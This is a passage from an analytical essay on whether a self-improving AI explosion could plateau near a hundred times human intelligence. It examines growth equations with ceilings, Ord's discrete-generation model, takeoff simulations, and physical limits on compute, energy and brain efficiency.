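| The best machine is a hundred times human level | Changes | Changes |

Changing the scale used to measure intelligence, while keeping the machines in the same order, does not affect the dates of a weak explosion or which machine is best. It can affect whether intelligence rises far above the human level. For example, Chalmers's series of halving gains is a failed explosion because it never gets more than about 21% above the human level. If every score is raised to the 24th power, with the human level still at 1, the order of the machines stays the same, but the first gain of 10% becomes almost tenfold. The series then ends slightly more than a hundred times above the human level,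 so the same machines now count as a weak explosion.

### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers anticipated this problem, writing that if Good's argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that match intuition well enough that people would ordinarily call a system with a very high score far more intelligent than a human.

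This excludes the 24th power, which would turn a modest difference between two people into a tenfold one, but it leaves many other scales. Most people would agree that humans are more intelligent than dogs and dogs more intelligent than worms, but few have any intuition about whether a human is ten or a thousand times as intelligent as a dog. Intuition gives an order and a rough sense of which gaps are large, but defining a hundredfold ceiling also requires ratios.

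Chalmers's other reply is to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". He calls the self-amplifying ability (programming, for example) G and the ability that people care about H. G amplifies itself if people can build a machine with more G than they have, and if every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build machines with G.

Chalmers requires only that G "loosely tracks" H, which means that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to produce it. H can therefore grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, and G doubles in each generation, then H takes ten generations to rise a hundredfold, while G takes seven.

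If G has a ceiling, loose tracking may not be enough to raise H a hundredfold, because G may never get high enough. In the example above, H would never rise a hundredfold if G stopped at a hundred times the human level. If H grew as the square root of G, that ceiling would limit H to ten times the human level. A hundredfold gain in G produces at least a hundredfold gain in H only if H rises at least in proportion to G, which Chalmers calls strict tracking.

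Chalmers also suggests a way to handle a weak link between G and H. G would only need to correlate with the ability to create systems with H, which he finds more plausible than a direct link. For example, a better designer of machines need not be any happier, but may be better at creating happy machines.

Today's models show why the link between capability scores and performance on real work needs evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. The index combines many benchmarks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its scores are harder to interpret than a length of time.

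Measuring a specific ability instead of intelligence still leaves a choice of scale. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, which is 13 times as large as a skilled person's fourfold one. But if we count doublings, the model achieved about 5.7 and the person two, so the model would be less than three times as good.

### Can anyone state a hundredfold ceiling?

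A hundredfold ceiling on intelligence in general has no definite meaning, because nobody has a scale that covers all of intelligence and on which one level can be a hundred times another. "A hundred times human intelligence" is therefore only a label for a level far above the human one. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse describes such a level about as well and doesn't imply that anyone has measured it.

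A ceiling on a specific ability can be precise if the ability has a natural unit and a true zero. The claim "AI will never do research more than a hundred times as fast as today's human researchers" could turn out to be false, once it specifies how to measure research. The claim "AI will never complete a task that would take one person more than two years" could also turn out to be false. It puts the ceiling at a hundred times today's time horizon of about a week.

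The second ceiling is much lower than the first. Machines at the first could do a century's worth of research in a year. Machines at the second might do no more than a competent employee could do in two years, although they could still be much faster or cheaper. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, machines will reach the second ceiling by the end of 2028.

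## How growth behaves as it nears a ceiling

A quantity that doubles every few months cannot keep doing so all the way up to a ceiling. With a ceiling at a hundred times the human level, growth that slowed early enough would be a gradual rise over decades instead of an explosion. If growth slowed only near the ceiling, the rise would be almost as abrupt as it would be without one. Growth equations show which to expect under different assumptions.

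### The standard equation

Many models of recursive self-improvement start from some version of this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of the most advanced AI, on a scale where the human level is 1, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much progress speeds up as A grows. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

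Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. Capability then grows at 100% a year at first, whatever the value of r, but its later growth depends heavily on r.

- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 1/2, the first takes ten months and the second 14, and A reaches 100 after 18 years.
- If r equals 1, growth is exponential. A doubles about every eight months and reaches 100 after 4.6 years.
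- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is singular. With r = 2, the first doubling takes six months and the second three. A reaches 100 after 0.99 years and would become infinite after exactly one year.

Diminishing returns never create a ceiling in this equation, however strong they are. With r = −1, A takes about 5,000 years to reach 100, and then keeps rising. Ord regards this as a by-product of the simple formula. More flexible equations can easily produce a plateau.

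Economists reach the standard equation through a model of research:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, L is the number of researchers, and λ measures how well they work in parallel, as in the previous section. The new quantity β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If L stays constant, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does all the research, L is the available computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI uses it. The exponent of A then becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, this exponent is above 1 and growth is singular, because the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

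Papers on automated AI research often use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is, but the two numbers differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years if AI did all the research and the ratio stayed at the value historical data suggest. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

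### Adding a ceiling

The simplest way to add a ceiling is to multiply the speed by a damping factor:

dA/dt = kA^r (1 − A/K)

K is the height of the ceiling. While A is far below K, the damping factor is close to 1 and has little effect. As A approaches K, the factor falls towards zero and growth stops.

The table shows how long A takes to reach various levels with and without a ceiling at 100. It is an original calculation to illustrate the equation, not a forecast from any published source. As before, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

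| r | Ceiling | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 50 | Years to reach 90 | Climb from 10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4.6 weeks |
| 2 | 100 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 6.9 weeks |
| 1 | None | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 100 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 4.4 years |
| 1/2 | None | 4.3 | 12.1 | 17.0 | 12.6 years |
| 1/2 | 100 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 34.4 | 29.8 years |

With the exponent r at 2, the ceiling adds a little over two weeks to the climb from 10 to 90. Lowering r from 2 to 1 makes the same climb more than 30 times as long. In this model, then, the ceiling hardly changes how abrupt the rise is, and the exponent matters far more.

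The ceiling takes effect late. When A is 10, growth is only 10% slower than it would be without a ceiling, which would be hard to detect in real data. With r = 2, the percentage growth rate keeps rising until A reaches 50, when capability is growing fast enough to double in ten days. A then goes from 50 to 90 in about 11 days, so someone watching for the growth rate to fall would have less than two weeks' warning that the plateau was near.

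The percentage growth rate peaks closer to the ceiling when r is higher. It peaks when A reaches (r − 1)/r of the ceiling, which is half the ceiling for r = 2, a third for r = 1.5 and 9% for r = 1.1. If r is 1 or less, the percentage growth rate falls from the start.

A very low ceiling prevents an explosion. If K is 2, machines at the human level are already at half the ceiling, so even with r = 2 their growth rate never rises, and they take about 18 months to reach 1.8 times the human level. With a ceiling of 1,000, machines pass 90 times the human level after 0.99 years and reach 900 times after 1.01 years, which is sooner than they reach 90 times with a ceiling of 100.

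### When the slowdown starts earlier

The seven-week figure for the climb depends on the damping factor. If the factor is 1 − log A/log K instead, growth at A = 10 is already half as fast as it would be without a ceiling, because 10 is halfway from 1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. With r = 2, the climb from 10 to 90 then takes a little over four months, about four times as long as without a ceiling. With r = 1, it takes 14 years. An early slowdown can lengthen the climb considerably, but a rise from 10 to 90 times the human level in four months is still very abrupt.

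Ord suggests a more general equation, in which f(A) stands for the speed of growth without a ceiling:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Growth in this equation stops where f(A) equals K, which is not always where A equals K. These are the same point when f(A) = A, the exponential case. But if f(A) is A² and K is 100, growth stops at A = 10. For growth to stop at A = 100, K would have to be 10,000.

Growth may slow because a system is already close to the best possible use of its resources and has little room left to improve. It may also slow because the system has become so large and complex that each change creates as many problems as it solves. Ord notes that complexity could stop growth well before AI reaches an optimum, so a plateau would not prove that the machines were close to perfect.

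### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

In the standard equation, all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is peculiar to equations in which the speed of growth is a power of A. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth at that level. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity. If the total is infinite, there is no singularity, even if growth is faster than any exponential.

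Kendiukhov's example, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of intelligence, corresponds to dA/dt = A log A. Its solution is doubly exponential, meaning the exponent grows exponentially. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this formula to one with a singularity because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

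Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that growth is singular. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. If the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time. The measure would still grow more than a hundredfold in 11 months.

In continuous models, only a narrow range of formulas gives growth between exponential and singular. Ord's main correction to the standard models makes growth of this kind much more likely.

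### Improvement in steps

Ord models self-improvement as a series of steps, each taking one generation time, because a laboratory has to finish training a model before the model can help design its successor. In a continuous equation, every tiny gain would immediately speed up the next one.

If every step takes the same amount of time, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of steps can occur before any given date and each adds a finite amount to capability. The same is true if step times vary but never fall below some minimum.

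Improving in discrete steps can delay an explosion without making it more gradual. In the example with r = 2 and no ceiling, continuous growth would make A infinite after one year. If AI instead improves only once every three months, at a speed set by its capability at the start of each step, A is about 3.7 after a year, 19 after 18 months, and 111 after 21 months. Capability rises a hundredfold nine months later than in the continuous version, but the last step alone multiplies it almost sixfold.

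Ord's singularity theorem sets out when growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date. Two conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient:

- Generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, a reference to the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the steps must add up to more than any finite amount. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

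Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the Zeno condition, because infinitely many of them fit into two years. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but too slowly for their total to stay finite.

Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if each generation multiplies capability by 2^A, an enormous factor. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, only slightly less, there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds just 1/n to capability. A singularity depends more on how quickly the generations follow one another than on how much each one contributes.

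A weak explosion has a ceiling on capability, so it fails the boundlessness condition and cannot become singular. If generation times cannot approach zero, as Ord expects, it would also fail the Zeno condition.

Generation time is different from doubling time, the more familiar measure. If each generation takes three months but brings a larger multiple than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then super-exponential but does not become infinite in a finite time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, also notes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner. Testing and validating more capable systems might even take longer.

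### The minimum generation time

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but it may do little to protect against a hundredfold rise. If each generation doubles capability and takes three months, seven generations raise it 128-fold in 21 months. This growth is only exponential, but it would still count as a weak explosion if it then stopped.

The gain per generation matters as much as the generation time. At 10% per three-month generation, a hundredfold rise takes just over 12 years. If each generation brought a tenfold gain, the same rise would take two generations, or six months.

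Ord describes a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows how much difference a minimum would make to a process that otherwise accelerates without limit. In the model, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

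Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. There is no longer a singularity, but a hundredfold rise, which takes about seven doublings, takes only 4.5 years instead of just under four. The minimum would delay a millionfold rise, which takes 20 doublings, by almost four years. So whether growth would be singular without limits matters a lot if the ceiling is very high, but little if it is a hundred times the starting level.

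The main obstacle to shorter generations at present is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could work around this by improving the same model repeatedly in post-training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability with less training. It is unclear how far either approach could go. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* also treats long training runs as one of two major obstacles, along with limited computing power for experiments, and concludes that both would slow progress.

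Ord doubts that cycles lasting only seconds, such as an agent's changes to its own tools, could drive an intelligence explosion on their own, because each cycle affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If the model itself stays the same, improvements to its tools soon run out.

### From human pace to the plateau

Ord describes how an intelligence explosion might unfold given both a minimum generation time and a ceiling on capability. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, so growth becomes super-exponential.

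This acceleration ends when generation times reach their minimum. Growth then continues exponentially at a machine pace, as long as each generation still improves capability by the same percentage. As capability approaches the ceiling, the gains shrink and the curve flattens.

An explosion can run into two separate limits, first on how fast capability grows and then on how high it can go. Growth can stop accelerating because the generation time has reached its minimum, so a steady growth rate doesn't show that the ceiling is near. If human research doubled capability once a year and full automation doubled it once a month, the growth rate could stop rising at that point and capability would still increase more than a hundredfold in the next seven months.

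The phases need not all be distinct. If the ceiling is low, capability may reach it while generation times are still falling, and there will be no period of steady growth at a machine pace. Growth could also become linear instead of exponential if, once generation times had reached their minimum, each generation added a fixed amount to capability instead of a fixed percentage.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, which would fit the beginning of the accelerating phase. But a faster pace can come from shorter generations, larger gains per generation, or both, and these have different implications for what happens next. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the part of post-training in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

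Whether growth is singular depends on how it behaves at every future level of capability, so even good measurements over a limited range cannot show whether it is. Ord accepts that strong returns over that range are some evidence for an explosion, and weak returns some evidence against one. He adds that small differences near the boundary between two kinds of growth lead to very different outcomes, and that measurements of intelligence are rough.

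### A simulation with a ceiling on software

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that AI progress will eventually run into limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025) include such a limit in a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The simulation begins when AI can do all the work of AI research. It holds computing power constant, so progress comes only from AI improving AI software.

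Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with different values for the three uncertain quantities that drive its results. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. The second is the ratio λ/β, which determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. The third is the distance to the ceiling on software efficiency. As software approaches the ceiling, the returns to research get worse and progress slows.

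Their ceiling is between about 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting level. To estimate it, Davidson asked various people how software could become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be. Others then reviewed the results.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall pace, which reflects both hardware and software improvements, although only software improves in the simulation.

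The height of the ceiling affects these probabilities directly, because a low ceiling can rule out the largest explosions and still allow smaller ones. If the ceiling is less than ten years of progress above the starting point, ten years of progress cannot happen in one year, however fast progress becomes. A ceiling eight years above the starting point would still leave ample room for three years of progress in one.

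When commenters online questioned the simulation's range of ceilings, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more probable. A wider range could also include lower ceilings, which would cut some of the smaller explosions short. The 60% and 20% figures are best read as the results of one set of guesses, and the guesses about the ceiling are among the most speculative.

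### A simulation built around research taste

Forecasters at AI Futures (2025) built a model that also allows computing power to grow. It centres on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the model, AI first takes over coding and then matches the best human researchers in taste. An intelligence explosion may follow, in which AI improves itself until its capability levels off at the limits of intelligence.

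The outcomes range from a takeoff of a few months to an explosion that fizzles out and reaches superintelligence only with more computing power. The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the forecasters call a taste-only singularity, in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Better coding matters less and less, because the supply of computing power for experiments limits how many ideas AI can test.

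*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates that if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17% of simulations, each takes at most about 70% as long as the one before, which is at least as fast as in the same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

These percentages make a large difference over seven doublings. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, all seven take about 6.5 years. If each takes 70% as long as the one before, all seven take about 18 months. Seven doublings would be a 128-fold increase in how much AI speeds up research, which is not the same as a 128-fold increase in intelligence.

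The forecasters leave the limits of intelligence out of this analysis of doublings because the limits slow progress only somewhat and usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence. But their definition of superintelligence is fairly modest. It requires a system to exceed the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks. A ceiling far above that level has little effect on when AI gets there, though it could have a large effect on what happens afterwards. If the ceiling were below that level, AI would never reach superintelligence.

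### Limits from the work that remains human

Research output can also have a ceiling even as AI itself keeps improving. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress. More capable AI can perform a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI does more work on those tasks with the same computing power. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and total computing power constant.

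If the share of tasks that AI can perform stops growing, greater efficiency eventually stops helping, because people still have to do the rest. Tadepalli's formula gives a maximum for research output even with unlimited computing power. With the value he uses for how easily one task can substitute for another, the maximum is about six times the output of the human researchers alone if AI can perform half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can perform 90%. These limits are higher than Amdahl's law suggests, because people can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones.

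The limit rises as AI becomes able to perform more tasks, but without better efficiency, AI has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. A lasting acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and efficiency is usually the weaker of the two. Lasting acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

Unlike Ord, Tadepalli finds no difference between lasting acceleration and singular growth, because his model treats improvement as continuous and uses powers of A. It therefore includes neither a minimum generation time nor the intermediate kind of growth that Ord describes. His definition also requires acceleration to continue as A goes to infinity. Growth with a ceiling can't meet that requirement, however abrupt it is, so the 49% is better understood as the chance of acceleration while any ceiling is still far away.

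A very large rise may not require such strong feedback. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with neither full automation of coding nor superhuman research taste. It assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000. A ceiling at a hundred times current efficiency would stop growth in most of these simulations before 2035.

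## Physical and technological limits on AI

A growth equation describes how AI approaches a ceiling, but the modeler has to supply the ceiling's height. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy and matter can support, though AI might stop improving far below that limit.

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. One, the limit of intelligence itself, would apply even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited resources. The other five come from resources and technology, and the cause of each suggests what might lift it.

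| Source of the ceiling | Why AI might stop there | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and matter | Even ideal hardware and algorithms can do only so much with the resources of one solar system | More energy and matter |
| Hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | A different kind of computer |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | A different kind of algorithm |
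| Training data | Little data exists on skills and situations that people rarely describe | New data, or algorithms that need less of it |
| Starting AI | Weaknesses in the first system may hold back all its successors | A fresh start with a different system |

A new paradigm could lift the hardware and algorithmic ceilings, and perhaps the last two as well, but it could not create more energy or matter. An AI that has stalled because of its own weaknesses may be unable to find the new paradigm, in which case people or a different AI would have to.

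Even a very capable AI may need time to lift the data ceiling. It can write its own math problems and check the answers, but it has to wait for experimental results to learn how a material ages or how patients respond to a drug.

Ord points out that intelligence explosions might not all end at the same level of intelligence if they can stop at different kinds of ceiling. Two laboratories that started from different systems could plateau at different levels.

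### Energy, distance and power

Computers use energy partly because they discard information. A computer that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the answer can no longer tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. At that minimum, one joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves.

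Reversible computing could get below Landauer's limit. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it rarely has to erase anything. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) describes how proponents hope to combine reversible algorithms with hardware that wastes almost no energy. No one has built a practical reversible computer.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, which is one tick of a one-gigahertz clock. Light would take about 42 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, while the fastest nerve signals cross 10 centimetres of brain in one millisecond. A planet-sized machine could do an enormous amount of computation, but its distant parts would be slow to respond to one another.

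Distance also limits how fast AI could gather resources. Our sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and the next nearest is more than four light years away. A civilisation that expands at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so doubling the time gives it at most about eight times as much matter. In the long run, this is far slower than exponential growth. Ord concludes that a machine that needed a galaxy's resources to reach some level of intelligence would take a very long time to get there.

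The sun is by far the largest source of power in the solar system. About 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, compared with the roughly 20 terawatts that people use. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's total output.

### How much better software could get

In what it describes as a rough research note, Forethought estimates how far each source of AI progress is from its physical limits, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. It estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, before reaching its limits.

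The estimate starts by comparing how much computation AI and people use to learn. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought guessed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations. If an operation is equally useful in a brain and in a model, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of five orders of magnitude.

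Human learning is not the most efficient kind possible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways AI could improve on it.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
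| A combination of the best human genetic variations | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of internal states between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest gain depends on a rule of thumb that language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) but, at one piece of data per second, takes in only about 10⁹ in 30 years. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on much more data could match a person while using 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. The brain may follow a different rule, so the range of possible gains starts at a factor of ten.

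The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and synapses that can learn only from what happens near them. The brain also cannot use one set of connection strengths in many places at once, which AI networks can do.

Multiplying all seven gains gives between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the five orders of magnitude between GPT-6 and a person gives 9 to 15, and Forethought takes the midpoint, 12.

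Most of these figures are educated guesses, and the total is far beyond anything in the historical record. According to Davidson and Houlden, Epoch AI found that over three years developers became about a hundred times more efficient at training a model as good as GPT-2, but it found no examples of much larger gains. The estimate also describes how much more AI could learn from a fixed amount of computation. It doesn't show how far that computation could be reduced, and no one could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce a single word.

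### Better chips and more of them

Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that this kind of chip could become about 200 times as efficient.

Landauer's limit allows about three million times as many operations per joule as today's hardware performs. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. At about ten erasures per operation, a joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Forethought rounds this gain to six orders of magnitude, and reversible computing might go further.

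The number of chips that can run depends on the power available. Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would multiply the power available to AI by 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

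Because the gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add. A software explosion could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, and better chips would bring the total to 18. An explosion that also increased chip production could reach 23 orders with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all the sun's energy.

These totals are estimates of how much room there is for progress, not predictions that AI will use it. They leave out regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought notes that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches physical limits.

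### Is there room for a hundredfold rise?

By these estimates, better software and better silicon chips could each raise effective compute a hundredfold. Giving AI 10% to 30% of the world's electricity would also be enough, without any improvement in technology.

A hundredfold rise in intelligence may take much more than a hundredfold gain in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden report an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold gain might bring. A company that started with 30,000 AIs as good as top human experts and thinking 30 times as fast as people might end up with 30 million AIs thinking 120 times as fast. Each would be about three times as far ahead of the top human expert as that expert is ahead of a median one.

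The company's AIs would do 4,000 times as much thinking as before, and each would think more than a hundred times as fast as a person. But an AI three expert-sized gaps ahead of the best human is not obviously a hundred times as intelligent. Six orders of magnitude may not be enough to raise the quality of each mind a hundredfold, even though they are plenty for a hundredfold rise in labour.

The effect of more computing power on machine ability depends heavily on how the two are related. If ability rises as a power of effective compute, a hundredfold rise in ability requires an exponent of at least 1/6 when effective compute grows by 12 orders of magnitude, or about 0.09 when it grows by 23. If instead each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed amount of ability equal to half the human level, machines that start at the human level would reach only 17 times that level after 32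 orders of magnitude of growth.

Very fast progress would quickly use up the remaining room for growth in effective training compute. This compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 12 orders of magnitude are equivalent to 12 years of progress at that rate. Davidson and Houlden calculate that fitting 30 years of progress into one would take either 30 orders of magnitude or a new paradigm that improved AI without much more effective compute. They think a new paradigm is more likely.

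### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional computer could be with the same power, size and training data. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware that matched it could keep improving at past rates for about 20 years, and an intelligence explosion might fit that progress into a much shorter time. If the brain is near the limit, machines that match it will have little room to improve their hardware.

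Cannell's case begins with Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts. At that energy, random heat would often flip the bit, so Cannell puts the energy needed for a reliable bit at up to one electronvolt, about 50 times as much. In his model, a signal uses this energy for each nanometre of wire it crosses. He calculates a minimum of about one watt for the brain's wiring, based on its length and how often neurons send signals, and estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses. The brain uses about ten watts, which would put it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

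*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step:

- A computer can recover part of the energy that represents a bit when it erases the bit, so reliability does not have to cost 50 times as much.
- Cannell's figures imply about 6,000 electronvolts for a synapse to multiply two 8-bit numbers in analogue form. The minimum for doing it digitally is less than 0.32.
- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

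Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit. Optical signals waste less, but he considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections inside a chip. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* lists drawbacks of reversible computers, including sensitivity to noise and errors that build up when a machine cannot erase them at every step. Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

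Experts who spoke to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also doubted that the brain is close to Landauer's limit. *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) records the physicist's view that this is very unlikely. For example, the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert similarly points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send one bit, but he adds that some biological processes, such as making proteins, are very efficient.

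The critics have the better case on the laws of physics, and Cannell largely concedes this. His argument is stronger as a claim about engineering. He estimates that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, are within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limits, which is close to Epoch AI's 200-fold estimate for silicon. Closing the gap of four orders of magnitude between that estimate and Landauer's limit would require technology that does not exist yet.

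Cannell also says he does not believe human ability is close to the limit for AI. He mainly argues against a sudden explosion in which an AI becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient on the hardware it already has. *Brain Efficiency* does not assess the methods people learn for science or programming, which could be poor even if the brain's hardware were ideal. Cannell accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

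### More power, more copies and more speed

Machines can outperform the brain without being as efficient. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on little energy. Planes burn far more fuel but get from New York to London much faster. Energy is cheap enough for AI to make the same trade-off. Another commenter estimated that powering a human-level AI would cost about $2,000 a year, far less than a salary.

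Cannell himself thinks the world could support billions of copies of a brain-sized network without dramatically increasing its power production. He calculates that such a network would need about 1,000 GPUs to hold it in memory, but that those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies at human speed, each using about a kilowatt.

If duplicated work meant that a hundredfold rise in research output took 10,000 times as many researchers, a laboratory of 1,000 people would need ten million AI researchers to achieve it. At a kilowatt each, they would need ten gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. That would be expensive but physically possible.

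Making a single mind faster is harder than running more copies of it. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while computer chips run at around a billion cycles a second. Cannell argues that GPUs lose this speed advantage when they simulate a large network, because they have to move so much data. On his account, adding GPUs increases the number of copies but not their speed.

A computer built like a brain, with memory and processing in the same place, could be faster. Cannell calculates that running one at a thousand times the brain's speed would take about ten kilowatts and produce about as much heat per unit of surface as a GPU. A hundredfold speed-up would therefore take about one kilowatt, so energy and heat would not rule out a mind a hundred times as fast as a human one, even if Cannell is right about the brain's efficiency. Nobody has built such a computer at the scale of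 a brain.

A millionfold speed-up would be much harder. The machine would use ten megawatts, and without cooling, a brain-sized version would become hotter than the surface of the sun. Commenters on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* suggested cooling a small computer by pumping liquid nitrogen over it. Cannell doubted this would be enough, because a smaller computer has less surface through which to lose heat.

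### Has evolution reached an upper bound?

Chalmers finds it implausible that people are already as intelligent as anything can be. It would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached an upper bound on intelligence. Evolution also works without foresight and has to build on what is already there. Davidson and Houlden give the example of a nerve in the giraffe that takes a detour down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began.

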